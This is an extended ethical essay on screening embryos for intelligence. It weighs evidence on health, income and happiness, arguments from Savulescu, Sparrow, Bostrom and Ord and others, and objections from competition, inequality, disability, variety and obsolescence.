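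The evidence is best for health. In 2011 a team led by Catherine Calvin combined 16 studies of more than a million people. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on an intelligence test in youth were 24% less likely to die during follow-up. Adjusting for the parents' social class hardly changed this, but adjusting for the person's own education roughly halved it. Intelligence may protect people partly through education, so the second adjustment could remove part of a real effect. If the whole association were causal, seven IQ points would lower the death rate by about 12%. Adult death rates double roughly every eight years of age, so a 12% reduction would add about a year and a half of life.

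Intelligence is less strongly linked to income than to education. Tarmo Strenze's 2007 review of studies that followed people over time found a correlation of about 0.2 between early test scores and later income, and of more than 0.5 between early test scores and later education. Jay Zagorsky found in an American survey that each IQ point was associated with an extra $234 to $616 in annual income. At that rate, seven points would correspond to about $1,600 to $4,300 a year. After allowing for other differences, Zagorsky found no sign that people with higher scores had accumulated more wealth.

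Intelligence may have no link to happiness over much of the IQ range. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) quotes the bioethicist Søren Holm, who saw "no connection between intelligence and happiness". Ruut Veenhoven and Yowon Choi reached much the same conclusion in 2012 from 23 studies of individuals, and Herasight's comparison of siblings also detected no difference. But a survey of 6,870 adults in England found that people with IQs between 70 and 99 were less happy than those between 120 and 129. Much of the gap seemed to come from worse health, lower incomes and needing help with everyday tasks. If those are the reasons, raising an IQ from 75 to 90 should do more for happiness than raising one from 120 to 135. But the parents who can afford embryo screening are more likely to be choosing in the upper part of the range.

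How much this matters depends on what makes a life good. Savulescu describes three kinds of theory, which identify a good life with happiness, with getting what one wants, or with things worth having in themselves, such as knowledge and close relationships. Disease is bad under all three, but the value of intelligence depends more on which theory is right. If knowledge and developed talents are good in themselves, intelligence benefits a child by making them easier to attain. If only happiness counts, the main benefit is the extra year or so of life. The premise that intelligence improves a life is therefore reasonable, but seven points would probably improve it only a little.

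Other traits may benefit a person as much as intelligence does. Savulescu cites Walter Mischel's experiments, in which four-year-olds could eat one marshmallow at once or wait and get two. Those who waited had more friends and better school results a decade later. In 2018 Tyler Watts and colleagues repeated the study with about 900 children and found that the association between waiting and later achievement was only half as large. It shrank by a further two-thirds when they controlled for family background and early ability. Self-control may still matter a great deal, but a single test of it in childhood predicts less than Savulescu supposed.

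### Whether parents should choose the best life

Many critics doubt that there is a single "best life" to choose. Anomaly, who defends enhancement, concedes that more of one valuable trait, such as creativity, may mean less of another, such as conscientiousness, and that nobody knows which traits will serve a child well in a fast-changing world. Savulescu's wording allows parents to pick either of two equally good prospects.

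However, two lives can be hard to rank without being equal. Suppose parents cannot say whether a musician's life or an engineer's would be better. If the two were exactly equal, making the engineer slightly cleverer would make the engineer's life better. But most people would still be unable to say which was better, which suggests that no common scale is precise enough for a few IQ points to decide between them.

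The difficulty arises constantly with real embryos, because "other things being equal" almost never holds. If a clinic ranks ten embryos for intelligence, heart disease and depression, and the three scores are unrelated, the chance that one embryo comes first on all three is one in a hundred. The parents will nearly always have to weigh one trait against another. Under procreative beneficence, the choice is clear when one embryo carries a serious disease, or when the embryos differ in little except predicted intelligence. Between those cases, it depends mostly on the parents' own values.

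A child's prospects also depend on other people's prejudices. Sparrow argues that in a racist, sexist and homophobic society the child with the best expected life would be white, male and straight, so parents who followed the principle would become complicit in injustice. Telling parents to ignore injustice would also be awkward, Sparrow thinks, because they would then probably have to select girls. This objection applies less to intelligence than to skin colour, because some benefits of intelligence, such as being able to understand a medicine label, do not depend on prejudice. Some of its value does depend on how society rewards it, for example through higher pay for people with degrees.

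Even if parents can identify the best prospect, they may have no duty to choose it. Sparrow (2007), in *Procreative Beneficence, Obligation, and Eugenics*, accuses Savulescu of sliding from the claim that parents have some reason to want the best for their children to the much stronger claim that they must try to produce the best child possible. Even very good parents don't do everything that would be best for their children. They move for work, keep weekends for themselves and buy the second-best violin, and hardly anyone thinks they have done wrong. Many philosophers hold more generally that an act can be admirable without being a duty.

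Savulescu and Kahane (2009), in *The moral obligation to create children with the best chance*, state the principle as a "significant moral reason", which other reasons can outweigh, rather than as a duty. This answers much of the complaint, but it also makes the principle much less dramatic than its reputation. A fertile couple would have to go through hormone injections, egg collection and the expense of IVF to gain a few IQ points, and could sensibly decide against it. A couple already having IVF would face a smaller extra cost, but Nucleus's analysis is still $6,000 or more, which is not trivial.

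Savulescu's handbook chapter goes further and claims that failing to enhance one's children would be wrong. He imagines two couples. The Neglectful Parents have a brilliant child who needs a cheap dietary supplement to stay brilliant. They don't provide it, and the child becomes average. The Lazy Parents have an average child whom the same supplement would make brilliant, and they don't provide it either. Each couple could have had a brilliant child at the same small cost, so Savulescu thinks they act equally wrongly. Since parents may improve a child's mind through diet and education, he sees no reason to treat genes differently.

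### The non-identity problem

The Lazy Parents' child could have been cleverer, but if parents have a child from an embryo with an average score, choosing another embryo would not have made that child cleverer, because someone else would have been born instead. This is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

McMahan and Savulescu illustrate it with a couple returning from Brazil during the Zika epidemic. If the couple conceive at once, they have Dom, whose brain the virus damages but whose life is still worth living. If they wait three months, they have Hannah, who is healthy. Dom cannot say that waiting would have been better for him, since he would never have existed. Hannah's life is good for her, but not better for her than the alternative, since she would not have existed to be worse off. The couple still seem to have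 a strong reason to wait.

McMahan and Savulescu test three accounts of that reason. On the *Comparative View*, concern for well-being gives people reasons only to make someone better off or to avoid making someone worse off. Choosing between embryos does neither, so the view implies that, effects on others aside, parents have no reason to pick a healthy embryo over a sick one, or even to avoid creating a child whose life would be pure misery. McMahan and Savulescu reject the view because of this implication.

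On the *Impersonal View*, only the goodness of the outcome matters, not whether anyone in particular is better off. This explains why the couple should wait for Hannah. But if deafness is a disadvantage, which McMahan and Savulescu assume for the sake of argument, the view also implies that selecting a deaf embryo is as bad as deafening a hearing baby. They also compare saving a 60-year-old patient, who will then live to 80, with arranging for a person who will live to 80 to be born instead of one who would live to 60. Each act adds twenty years, but most people think there is more reason to save the patient.

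Under McMahan and Savulescu's own *Two-Tier View*, both kinds of reason count, but reasons to make a particular person better off generally count for more. Parents then have a reason to select an embryo without cystic fibrosis, a serious inherited disease of the lungs and digestion, but a stronger reason to edit the disease out of an embryo that has it, provided the same person would exist either way. This contradicts the common opinion that selection is ethically preferable because it is safer. McMahan and Savulescu cite an estimate that ordinary people would accept a 20% chance of death to be cured of moderately severe cystic fibrosis, and they doubt that editing is that dangerous. Their confidence looks premature given the chromosome damage that Egli's group found in edited embryos, unless doctors can test for the damage and discard the affected embryos.

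Sparrow's objection begins with that testing. A clinic would edit several embryos, test them all and implant the one that turned out best. The decision to edit would also change when the couple conceived, and so which sperm met which egg. Without editing, a different child would almost certainly have been born, so editing has not made the edited child better off. Sparrow allows a possible exception for embryos cloned from a single line of edited cells, a method doctors have never used to produce a baby.

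Tom Douglas and Katrien Devolder had already noticed that this reasoning strangely implies that editing would benefit the child only when the defect was trivial. Parents who could not edit an embryo with a grave disease would probably discard it, but they might implant one with a trivial defect anyway.

McMahan and Savulescu answer Sparrow's article, published two years before theirs, by reversing the case. In their example, parents who want a disabled child edit a disorder into several embryos and implant the one with the most severe form. Their daughter complains that she could have lived without the disorder. The parents reply that if her embryo had been less badly affected, they would have implanted another, so she should be glad to exist. Hardly anyone would accept that excuse. McMahan and Savulescu conclude that if inserting the gene makes her worse off, removing it in the same circumstances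 makes a child better off.

They seem right about the daughter, who has to live with a disorder that her parents deliberately gave her. The case for a benefit is a little weaker. If no clinic would have implanted the embryo unedited, then without editing the child would not have been born at all. Whether editing benefited her depends on whether one compares her life with what could have happened, which is being born with the disease, or with what would have happened, which is not being born. Philosophers have not settled which comparison is correct. A 2022 commentary on Sparrow's article in the *American Journal of Bioethics* dismisses the distinction between affecting a particular person and changing who is born as unhelpful in practical ethics. That seems too quick, because the distinction affects who can complain when something goes wrong.

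Selecting an embryo has an advantage over editing one when side effects are uncertain, as they are for intelligence. McMahan and Savulescu illustrate this with two couples who want a creative child, assuming that genes for creativity also raise the risk of bipolar disorder. One couple select an embryo that already has those genes, and the other edit the genes into their only embryo. Both children become severely ill and show little creativity, but only the edited child can say that she would have been well if her parents had not changed her genes.

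For now, selection is also the only way parents can choose intelligence. Editing for it would take dozens or hundreds of changes, and McMahan and Savulescu accept that a radical enough change to an embryo might produce a different person. Choosing a high-scoring embryo benefits no child who would otherwise have been less intelligent, so the reason to do it is of the weaker kind. If a couple could spend $6,000 either on ranking embryos or on helping a child they already have, with the same gain in well-being, the Two-Tier View favours helping the existing child.

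### Benefits to everyone else

Embryo selection can make other people better off even though it doesn't benefit the child. A patient who recovers with a newly discovered drug would otherwise have stayed ill, so the non-identity problem doesn't weaken this part of the argument. Bostrom and Ord add that a more capable younger generation could produce more resources for the elderly. Discoveries are especially valuable because any number of people can use them, so one person who invents a better battery benefits millions who could never have invented it.

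Small changes in average intelligence can have large effects at the top of the range. IQ scores follow a bell curve, and only about 0.14% of people exceed 145, which is three standard deviations above average. If a group's average rises by half a standard deviation, to 107.5, the cut-off is only two and a half standard deviations away, and about 0.62% of the group exceed it. That is more than four times as many:

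| | Average IQ | Share above 145 | Number per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without selection | 100 | 0.14% | 1,350 |
| Average raised by half a standard deviation | 107.5 | 0.62% | 6,210 |

This calculation slightly overstates the effect of embryo selection. Always choosing the top embryo also makes the selected children more alike, which lowers the share above 145 to roughly 0.5%. That figure applies only to the selected children, and about one American baby in forty is born after IVF. If selection raised the IQs of all those babies by an average of half a standard deviation, the number of American children above 145 would rise by only about 7%, and many of the families don't have the ten embryos needed for a gain that large.

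There is some evidence that greater intelligence would lead to better decisions and useful inventions, though Holm thought there was little. American researchers have followed people who scored in the top 1% on a mathematics test at about 13. The top quarter of this group earned more doctorates and patents than the bottom quarter. This supports the idea that greater ability helps even at the very top, but it doesn't show that more such people would produce proportionately more discoveries. They would also need laboratories and teachers, and some would compete to make the same discovery. Others might use science to do harm.

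Removing lead from petrol and paint gives a better idea of what a population-wide change is worth. In 2002 Scott Grosse and colleagues estimated that falling lead levels had raised the IQs of American preschool children by 2.2 to 4.7 points, compared with what they would have been at late-1970s lead levels. They valued the extra lifetime earnings of the children born in a single year at $110 billion to $319 billion. The gain per child was smaller than Herasight's figures imply for the best of ten embryos, but nearly every child received it.

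In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom similarly expected the effects of embryo selection on society over the next 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic, even though they calculated that picking the best of ten embryos could eventually add about 11.5 IQ points. That figure assumes much better genetic prediction than anyone has achieved. Larger effects could build up over several generations, or come sooner if laboratories learned to make human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which would let parents choose from hundreds of embryos. Sparrow notes that scientists have made eggs and sperm this way in mice, but not yet in humans.

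### The reversal test

Many people think that raising intelligence would do more harm than good even if it were safe. Bostrom and Ord suspect that some of them simply prefer things as they are, a tendency psychologists call *status quo bias*. In one experiment, researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a bar of chocolate, then offered to swap it for the other. About 90% kept what they had, although roughly half should have preferred the other gift. Bostrom and Ord admit that the students may just have grown fond of their gifts, but other experiments are harder to explain that way.

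Their *reversal test* is a way to detect the bias. Someone who thinks that raising intelligence would have bad consequences should ask whether lowering it would too. If they think so, they believe that today's level is better than anything slightly above or below it. This could be true, but it would be a remarkable coincidence, so they owe an explanation, and failing to give one is reason to suspect bias.

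Bostrom and Ord consider several possible reasons for keeping human intelligence at its current level. Evolution may have found the best level, as it probably did for the size of the heart relative to the body. But human ancestors didn't need modern skills such as reading contracts, and a larger brain used scarce food and made birth more dangerous, which matters less where food is plentiful and surgeons can perform caesareans. The change may also be more trouble than it is worth, as switching to the metric system might be for the United States. Bostrom and Ord reply that schools would have to rewrite their lessons only once, while the benefits would last. Unknown risks are a weaker objection than they seem, since greater intelligence might help people deal with pandemics and other dangers. And someone who cares only about benefits to particular people still has to explain why people don't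 try to lower their own intelligence.

Bostrom and Ord strengthen their reversal test with a thought experiment they call the *double reversal test*. A chemical that nobody can remove from the water supply starts to cause mild brain damage, and doctors offset the damage exactly with a safe, permanent gene therapy. Nearly everyone would approve. Years later the chemical disappears, and people are about to become more intelligent than they were before it arrived. Almost nobody would want to add poison to the water to prevent this. But letting it happen has much the same consequences as enhancing people who never drank the poison, so it is hard to welcome the first and oppose the second because of its consequences.

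The argument works well against people who object only that higher intelligence would make everyone bored or competitive, but it shifts the burden of proof without proving that enhancement is desirable. It deals only with consequences, so it cannot rule out a duty not to interfere with embryos. It is less decisive about very large changes, because a large increase is more likely to overshoot the best level of intelligence. It also doesn't favour every enhancement. Bostrom and Ord see no obvious benefit in making everyone four inches taller, since people would have to replace their doors, cars and clothes.

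Nor does the test show that parents who refuse to rank their embryos are biased. Anomaly and Johnson imagine a couple with three embryos that differ only in predicted intelligence, which is below average, average or above average. If the couple deliberately pick the average one, they need a reason for avoiding the other two, but they don't need one if they choose at random, because then they are not aiming for the average. They may agree with the philosopher Michael Sandel that parents should control less about their children. Bostrom and Ord accept that Sandel's view may pass the test, because he seems to want parents to have less influence than they have today.

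## Objections to choosing intelligence

Bostrom and Ord ask whether higher intelligence would be good for people in general, but parents who pay a clinic to rank their embryos are thinking of one child, and they partly hope that this child will do better than other people's. In the autumn of 2025, Nucleus put up posters in the New York subway that read "Have a smarter baby". Fechtel (2026), in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, says the company knew its audience, since some of the city's preschools already teach toddlers Mandarin and parents struggle to get a place.

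### Competition for the same places

A *positional good* is one whose value to its holder depends on having more of it than others. Intelligence is partly positional. It helps people understand a medicine label however clever their neighbours are, but it gets them into a sought-after school only if they outscore other applicants. Ball (2023), in *Imagine you could select your future child based on likely intelligence*, reports a survey in which more than four in ten Americans said they would use an embryo test to raise a child's chance of entering a top school by 2 per cent. If all of them did so, the schools would still have the same number of places.

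Suppose that two families, the Garcias and the Lees, each have a child, and that a $100,000 scholarship will go to the child with the higher IQ. Without selection, each child has an even chance, so each family's expected winnings are $50,000. Embryo ranking costs $6,000 and adds seven IQ points. The difference between two unrelated children's IQs has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 points, so a seven-point advantage raises a child's chance of winning from 50% to about 63%.

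| | Garcias expect | Lees expect |
|---|---|---|
| Neither family selects | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Only the Garcias select | $57,000 | $37,000 |
| Only the Lees select | $37,000 | $57,000 |
| Both families select | $44,000 | $44,000 |

The Garcias and the Lees are each $7,000 better off if they select, whatever the other family does. So both pay to select, their advantages cancel out, and each family ends up $6,000 poorer than if neither had selected.

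Selection may also benefit both families if a cleverer child grows up to be a better doctor or pay more tax. If each selected child brings every family a benefit worth *s*, then when both select, each family expects $44,000 + 2*s*. With *s* at $1,000, each expects $46,000, which is less than the $50,000 they would expect if neither selected. With *s* at $4,000, each expects $52,000, which is more. They break even at $3,000. The scholarship does not affect this comparison, so both families are better off selecting only if everything else that a selected child gains or gives to others is worth more than the $6,000.

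Choosing intelligence is probably worthwhile, though not by a wide margin. If the link between intelligence and long life is causal, seven more IQ points add about a year and a half of life without shortening anyone else's. At $50,000 per year of life, discounted by 3% a year because the benefit arrives some eighty years later, that gain is worth about $7,000 today. Higher earnings are harder to interpret, because some of the extra pay rewards more useful work and some comes from getting a job that another applicant would have done nearly as well.

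There is also some evidence for shared benefits. *Great minds think different* (Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu, 2019) cites the economist Garett Jones's review of experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same structure as the table above. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points on their university's average entrance-test score, but universities differ in many other ways. An opinion article in UnHerd (2018) points out that people in countries with higher average intelligence are happier, richer and live longer, but rich countries also have better food and schools, which raise test scores.

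A couple already having IVF can therefore expect selection to do some good on balance, even if everyone else selects too. The objection is stronger for a couple who would undergo IVF only to choose a more intelligent child, because they would pay much more.

In the same example, however, if *s* is $4,000 and only the Garcias can afford to select, the Lees expect $41,000, which is $9,000 less than if embryo selection had never existed. The Lees would break even only if *s* rose to $13,000.

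### Who can pay, and whether the advantage would compound

Nucleus charges $6,000, but screening elsewhere can cost as much as $50,000. A couple who don't otherwise need IVF must also pay for that, usually $15,000 to $25,000 for one cycle in the United States. Even with Nucleus's screening, the total is between a quarter and a little over a third of the median American household's yearly income, about $84,000 in 2024. Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover IVF (Martschenko and Trejo, 2026, *Emerging embryo selection technologies are currently little more than snake oil*). Ghirardi, Van Hootegem and Harden wrote in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026 that embryo screening for behavioural traits "is no longer speculative", since anyone in the United States who wants to become a parent can pay for it.

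The bioethicist Martschenko and the sociologist Trejo think that most of what the companies sell today hardly works, but they fear that unequal access will deepen inequality as the scores improve. These views are consistent because a test that doesn't work gives no advantage to the children of rich parents who buy it.

Selecting embryos for intelligence would widen the IQ gap between rich and poor children if most well-off families did it and poor families did not. Sophie von Stumm and Robert Plomin followed nearly 15,000 British children and found that those from privileged homes scored about six IQ points higher than those from poor homes at age two, and that the gap had almost tripled by 16. If every privileged family gained seven points by choosing from ten embryos and no poor family did, the gap at 16 would grow by about two-fifths. So few families select embryos now that no survey could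 detect the effect.

Some people in the industry expect the advantage to build up. D'Agostino quotes a partner at Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that invested in Nucleus, as saying that "in the future" embryo selection will be "the trust fund". Herasight's in-house philosopher has said that repeated selection could open an intelligence gap between enhanced and unenhanced people. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 literature review, reports the fear of a permanent split into genetic "haves" and "have-nots". The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, however, thinks selection will have no lasting genetic consequences unless the wealthy marry only each other, according to D'Agostino.

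In a rough model, children inherit, on average, the midpoint of their parents' genetic advantages. If a selected child with a seven-point advantage has children with someone from an unselected family, those children start with an average advantage of three and a half points, plus whatever a new round of selection adds.

| Generation | Family selects once, then marries out | Family selects every time, but marries out | Family selects every time and marries only other such families |
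|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 10.5 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 12.3 | 21 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 13.1 | 28 |

Henrich is right that the advantage fades if a family stops buying, and that it grows without limit only if buyers marry each other. But D'Agostino replies that a genetic class needs only enough people who can pay, and the middle column partly supports this. A family that selects in every generation keeps a lead of up to 14 points even if its children always marry non-buyers. People also tend to marry partners of similar intelligence, so real families would fall between the middle and right-hand columns. The right-hand column overstates the growth, because each round of selection uses up some of the variation it works on, and scores built from today's population will fit later ones less well. Prices and laws will also probably change over the four generations, which take about a century.

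### Market, subsidy or ban

The UnHerd article makes the usual argument for leaving genetic editing to the market. Rich people have always been able to boost their children's intelligence through better food and schooling, which became available to poorer people as prices fell. The article adds that editing puts its benefits into a gene pool that everyone shares. But not all of the technology has become cheaper. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and now costs a few hundred dollars, while IVF has remained expensive because it takes skilled staff and weeks of a patient's time. The genetic benefit does spread through marriage, but it halves each time.

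Subsidies would directly reduce what parents pay for embryo selection. A commentary from The Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, argues that inequality is not inevitable if people have a right to basic embryo selection for health, and that European countries could provide it through public health care. It urges much more caution about selection for traits unrelated to disease. *The new frontier in assisted reproduction* contrasts Israel's enthusiasm for reproductive technology with Germany's legal caution. Israel pays for IVF until a woman has two children, which shows that public funding on a large scale is possible.

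Ranking embryos for the roughly 100,000 American babies born each year through IVF would cost about $600 million, but it would not help families who cannot afford IVF. Offering free IVF and ranking for all 3.6 million births would cost more than $90 billion a year, and millions of healthy women would need hormone injections and egg collection. The benefit would still be unequal because the scores work less well for people without European ancestry, and only better data can close that gap.

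British clinics may not choose embryos by polygenic score, as Peter Thompson, who heads the country's fertility regulator, explains in *PGT-P is not lawful in the UK, is not supported by evidence*. But some patients have asked clinics there for their embryos' raw genetic data and sent it to an American company to rank the embryos. Trejo, in *New tech allows parents to 'score' IVF embryos for desirable traits*, describes bans with loopholes in Germany and France too, and wants the United States to regulate a market that now gives families who are already ahead a further advantage. A ban that people can get round mainly excludes those without the money to travel or the knowledge to find the loophole. It still keeps advertising slogans off the subway, and fewer families compete in this way.

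The best policy depends largely on the size of the shared benefit. A ban saves families a pointless expense if the benefit is small, but prevents a valuable gain if it is large. Neither a ban nor a subsidy would change much yet, because the gains are so small and the buyers so few. A government with $600 million to spend on children's minds could do more good by helping existing children, including those whose parents never considered IVF. Rules on accuracy and advertising are more urgent. Trejo finds no agreed standard for when a score is good enough to use, and little that requires companies to disclose the studies behind their products.

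### Disability and respect

In 2018 Genomic Prediction, a company in New Jersey, was talking to IVF clinics about a test to identify embryos with a high chance of an IQ 25 points below average. It said it would screen for intelligence only in cases of "mental disability". *A "repugnant" new test could screen out less intelligent IVF embryos*, from the Society for the Protection of Unborn Children (SPUC), condemned the plan. SPUC campaigns against discarding any embryo, but many people who accept IVF also felt that the test demeaned people with low intelligence.

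The bioethicist Adrienne Asch, who was blind, made the best-known objection to selecting against disability. She argued that parents who reject an embryo because of a disability let a single trait stand for the whole of a future child. Parents do seem to do this with intellectual disability. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has written about her daughter Sesha, who cannot speak and needs constant care, but who takes great pleasure in music and in the people she loves. An IQ score leaves all of that out. If parents routinely avoid having such children, Sesha and others like her may reasonably suspect that society would rather they had not been born.

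The usual reply is that people can prefer a trait without thinking that those who have it are worth more. Governments took lead out of petrol partly to protect children's intelligence, and hardly anyone thinks this insulted people with low IQs. A critic may answer that removing lead protects the same child, whereas selection replaces one possible child with another. But the advice to delay pregnancy during the Zika epidemic also replaced one possible child with another, and few people found it insulting. A couple can choose an embryo because its life will probably be easier, and still believe that a child from any of the others would have had the same rights and the same claim on their love.

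That reply is a better defense of parents than of advertisers. The advertising slogan "Have your best baby" ranks babies, and a person with an intellectual disability who reads it on a subway platform can reasonably take it literally.

Selection could also harm people who have a condition, even if it doesn't insult them. As their numbers fall, they may find fewer specialist services, and strangers may blame their parents for not having tested. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, lists stigma against particular traits as a likely harm and recommends that professional bodies and governments consider a ban, perhaps later allowing cautious use for serious diseases that begin late in life. Experience with Down syndrome, for which prenatal testing has been common for decades, is mildly encouraging. In Denmark, nearly all women who receive the diagnosis end the pregnancy.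 Yet in the United States, where testing is also widespread, the life expectancy of people with Down syndrome rose from about 25 in 1983 to about 60. Testing didn't cause that improvement and may have slowed it, but it clearly didn't lead doctors to give up on these patients.

Ranking embryos by polygenic score would hardly affect the number of people with severe intellectual disabilities. In 2016 Avi Reichenberg and colleagues found that siblings of people with severe intellectual disability had roughly average IQs, while siblings of people with mild disability scored below average. This suggests that severe cases mostly come from rare mutations or accidents of development, which a score built from common variants misses. Mild cases are largely the low end of ordinary variation. If selection raises the expected IQ of an average couple's child from 100 to 107, the chance of an IQ below 70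 falls from about 2.3% to 0.7%. The objection from disability therefore applies most to tests for single genes and chromosomes, which clinics already use widely, and to people with mild disabilities, whom many of their neighbours would not consider disabled.

### Loss of variety

Another fear is that parents who all want the same traits will produce people who are too alike. For intelligence, the loss of variation would be small. If every couple in a country picked the embryo with the highest genetic score out of ten, the standard deviation of IQ would fall only from 15 to about 14.5, because the score accounts for a small part of the difference between siblings and selection leaves most of the differences between families unchanged.

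Anomaly and colleagues make a better case for preserving variety, but their case is about personality and styles of thinking, not general intelligence. They regard general intelligence as useful in almost any life and expect many parents to want more of it, "at least up to a point". Other traits involve more of a trade-off. In some studies, people who are bad at ignoring irrelevant information do better on tests of creativity, perhaps because their minds wander to useful ideas. Parents cannot know whether a child will have more need of focus or creativity, and a society probably needs people with each.

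Choices that are best for each child can be bad for society as a whole. Extraverts tend to have better social relationships and less depression, so parents who care about their child's happiness have reason to choose extraversion. But introverts are often good at working through a problem alone. Anomaly and colleagues give the example of Apple, which the introverted engineer Steve Wozniak founded with the showman Steve Jobs. If every family chose extraversion, there would be too few people like Wozniak.

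The evidence that mixed groups do better is weaker than this argument implies. Anomaly and colleagues rely partly on a 2004 paper by Lu Hong and Scott Page. In its mathematical model, a varied group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the best individuals. The mathematician Abigail Thompson later objected that the paper's theorem was close to trivial and had little bearing on real teams. Anomaly and colleagues themselves warn against too much variety, since people with radically different values find it hard to trust each other. They think there is a best range of variety but don't claim to know what it is.

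They nevertheless oppose a ban. Evolution favoured survival and reproduction, so the present mix of personalities is unlikely to be the best for modern life. A tendency to worry was useful when predators were about, but today it can lead to depression. They also doubt that officials would choose a better mix than parents would, because officials have narrow ideas about which traits matter. They prefer what the political scientist Amy Gutmann calls *regulatory parsimony*, which they interpret as setting a few simple rules against serious harm and leaving everything else to families and social norms. If introverts became scarce, employers would value them more and parents would start choosing them again.

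Some argue that imbalances in the traits parents choose would correct themselves, and cite as evidence that choosing a child's sex has caused no major imbalance in Western countries. But in South Korea, where many parents used to prefer sons, about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls in 1990, and the ratio did not return to normal until about 2007, with help from laws and a change in attitudes. A shortage of introverts would be harder to notice than a shortage of girls, and if parents responded by choosing introverted children, those children would take twenty years to become adults.

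### Children who go out of date

Sparrow's objection applies to editing embryos rather than selecting them. *Yesterday's child* (Sparrow, 2019) points out that nobody can yet edit embryos for intelligence, so enthusiasts must assume that the technology is about to improve quickly if the debate is to be urgent. But if it does, children conceived in 2035 will have better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 will have better ones still. Each group of enhanced children will become obsolete, because effective genetic enhancement has to happen in the embryo and can't be updated later.

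Sparrow expects employers to prefer the latest group for a few years and then move on to the next, while parents who wanted the best for their child watch a neighbour's younger child receive something better. He called this an "enhanced rat race" in an earlier paper, *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (2015). There would also never be a right time to conceive, since waiting another year would always bring better genes. People also seem to suffer more from being behind than they benefit from being ahead. Sparrow cites a study by David Card and colleagues, who told some University of California employees about a website listing their colleagues' salaries. Those paid less than their peers became less satisfied with their jobs, but those paid more did not become happier.

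Sparrow thinks outdated genes would be different from the outdated skills that workers already face, because people can retrain, an outdated skill usually affects only one part of life, and most of us regard our genes as closer to who we are. Sparrow also doubts that people would keep distinguishing between a trait and the person who has it, because steady progress would make each generation, and not just its genes, seem better than the last. Sparrow connects this with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's fear that genetic design would blur the line between people and things.

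Owen Schaefer's reply, *Towards Realism about Genetic Enhancement* (2019), challenges the assumption that progress will be rapid, and Savulescu's, *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, calls it speculation. Sparrow is sceptical too and adopts the assumption only for the sake of argument. If someone promises rapid progress, they must also accept obsolescence. Someone who expects slow progress can escape the argument, but must admit that editing for intelligence is not a pressing matter.

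Embryo selection seems likely to produce only a mild form of the problem. A genetic score that captured everything geneticists can now detect would raise the gain from choosing among ten embryos by only about three IQ points. Average IQ scores rose by about that much per decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. Grandparents who would have scored 15 points below their grandchildren on the same test didn't become a lower caste. Sparrow could fairly answer that better schooling and health caused that rise, and that nobody's parents had paid for it.

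Even with rapid progress, an enhancement loses only its competitive benefits. A woman with an IQ of 115 can read her lease just as well after smarter people are born, and she keeps her better health. She may even benefit from what the younger people invent. She does lose her competitive position, so obsolescence is largely the same problem as in the case of the Garcias and the Lees, except that the Lees' child is born ten years later.

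### What applies to private tutoring too

Competition is no more of a problem for embryo ranking than for private tutoring, so anyone who wants to ban embryo ranking only because it is an arms race should also want to restrict tutoring. About 80% of South Korean schoolchildren take private lessons, and the competition became so exhausting that Seoul makes its cramming schools close at 10 p.m. The two practices also have effects of similar size. In 2020 Andre Nickow and colleagues reviewed 96 randomised trials and found that tutoring raised school test results by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. That would be about five and a half points on the IQ scale, although school tests measure what children have learned as well as how well they reason.

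Access to embryo selection, like access to tutoring, is unequal, but genetic inequality is harder to correct. A school can offer free tutoring to a ten-year-old whose parents could not afford it earlier, but by then it is too late to select an embryo. Descendants can also inherit the genetic advantage without further payment, though it shrinks when they have children with people who lack it. Tutored parents may pass on books and good habits, but they have to make the effort again with each child.

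The worry about variety depends more on what parents aim for than on the method they use. Anomaly and colleagues extend their argument to every powerful technology that shapes children's development. A school system that drills all its pupils for the same examination could narrow their minds more than a half-point change in the spread of IQ would. Sparrow's worry about obsolescence, however, applies only to genetic changes, because adults can update their education by taking another course.

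The disability objection is also specific to selection. A tutor works with whichever child comes, and may spend the most time on the one who finds reading hardest. Parents who rank embryos by predicted intelligence leave the lowest-scoring one frozen. Even if they mean no disrespect, they should be able to explain why their choice isn't a judgement on people who score low.

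## What would count as a moral improvement

A couple who rank their embryos by predicted intelligence know roughly what they are selecting for. A clinic ranking the same embryos by goodness would first have to decide what makes a person good, and the embryo ranked first under one answer might rank last under another. In *Moral Blindness*, Harris (2016) thought the question of what makes something a moral enhancement needed a whole book, which he wrote.

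### Four definitions

Douglas counts a change as a moral improvement if it gives a person better motives, "taken in sum". Motives here are the thoughts and feelings that lead a person to act unless other motives prevent it. People with better motives may not behave better. Because philosophers disagree about which motives are good, Douglas concentrates on emotions that hardly anyone would defend. A strong aversion to a racial group, for example, can bias people's reasoning and limit their sympathy, so there is a case for weakening it whether morality depends on reason or on feeling.

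Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They use "altruism" to mean vividly sensing what other people feel and wanting them to feel good rather than suffer. The second part is essential because betraying people also takes some skill at understanding what they think and feel. Carter and Gordon explain in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that this sense of justice consists mainly of reactions to how people treat each other, such as gratitude for a favour, anger at an injury and guilt after causing one.

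Mark Walker wants to promote virtues, which he understands as lasting patterns of behaviour. *Introduction* (2016), a journal article about Walker's programme, lists truthfulness, justice and caring. A proposal on the website of IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, describes the aim as promoting genes that influence how people acquire virtues, so children would still have to learn them.

People can behave well without having good motives. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he fears losing customers behaves honestly without an honest motive. Similarly, an ankle tag may keep a burglar at home without making him morally better. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Enharrisment*, distinguish moral enhancement from interventions that promote moral behaviour but undermine freedom.

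Harris (2010) argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that moral expertise is knowing what is good and what is likely to bring it about, not "being better at being good". He therefore holds that the way to improve people morally is to improve their judgement, through upbringing, education and cognitive enhancement, rather than to adjust their feelings.

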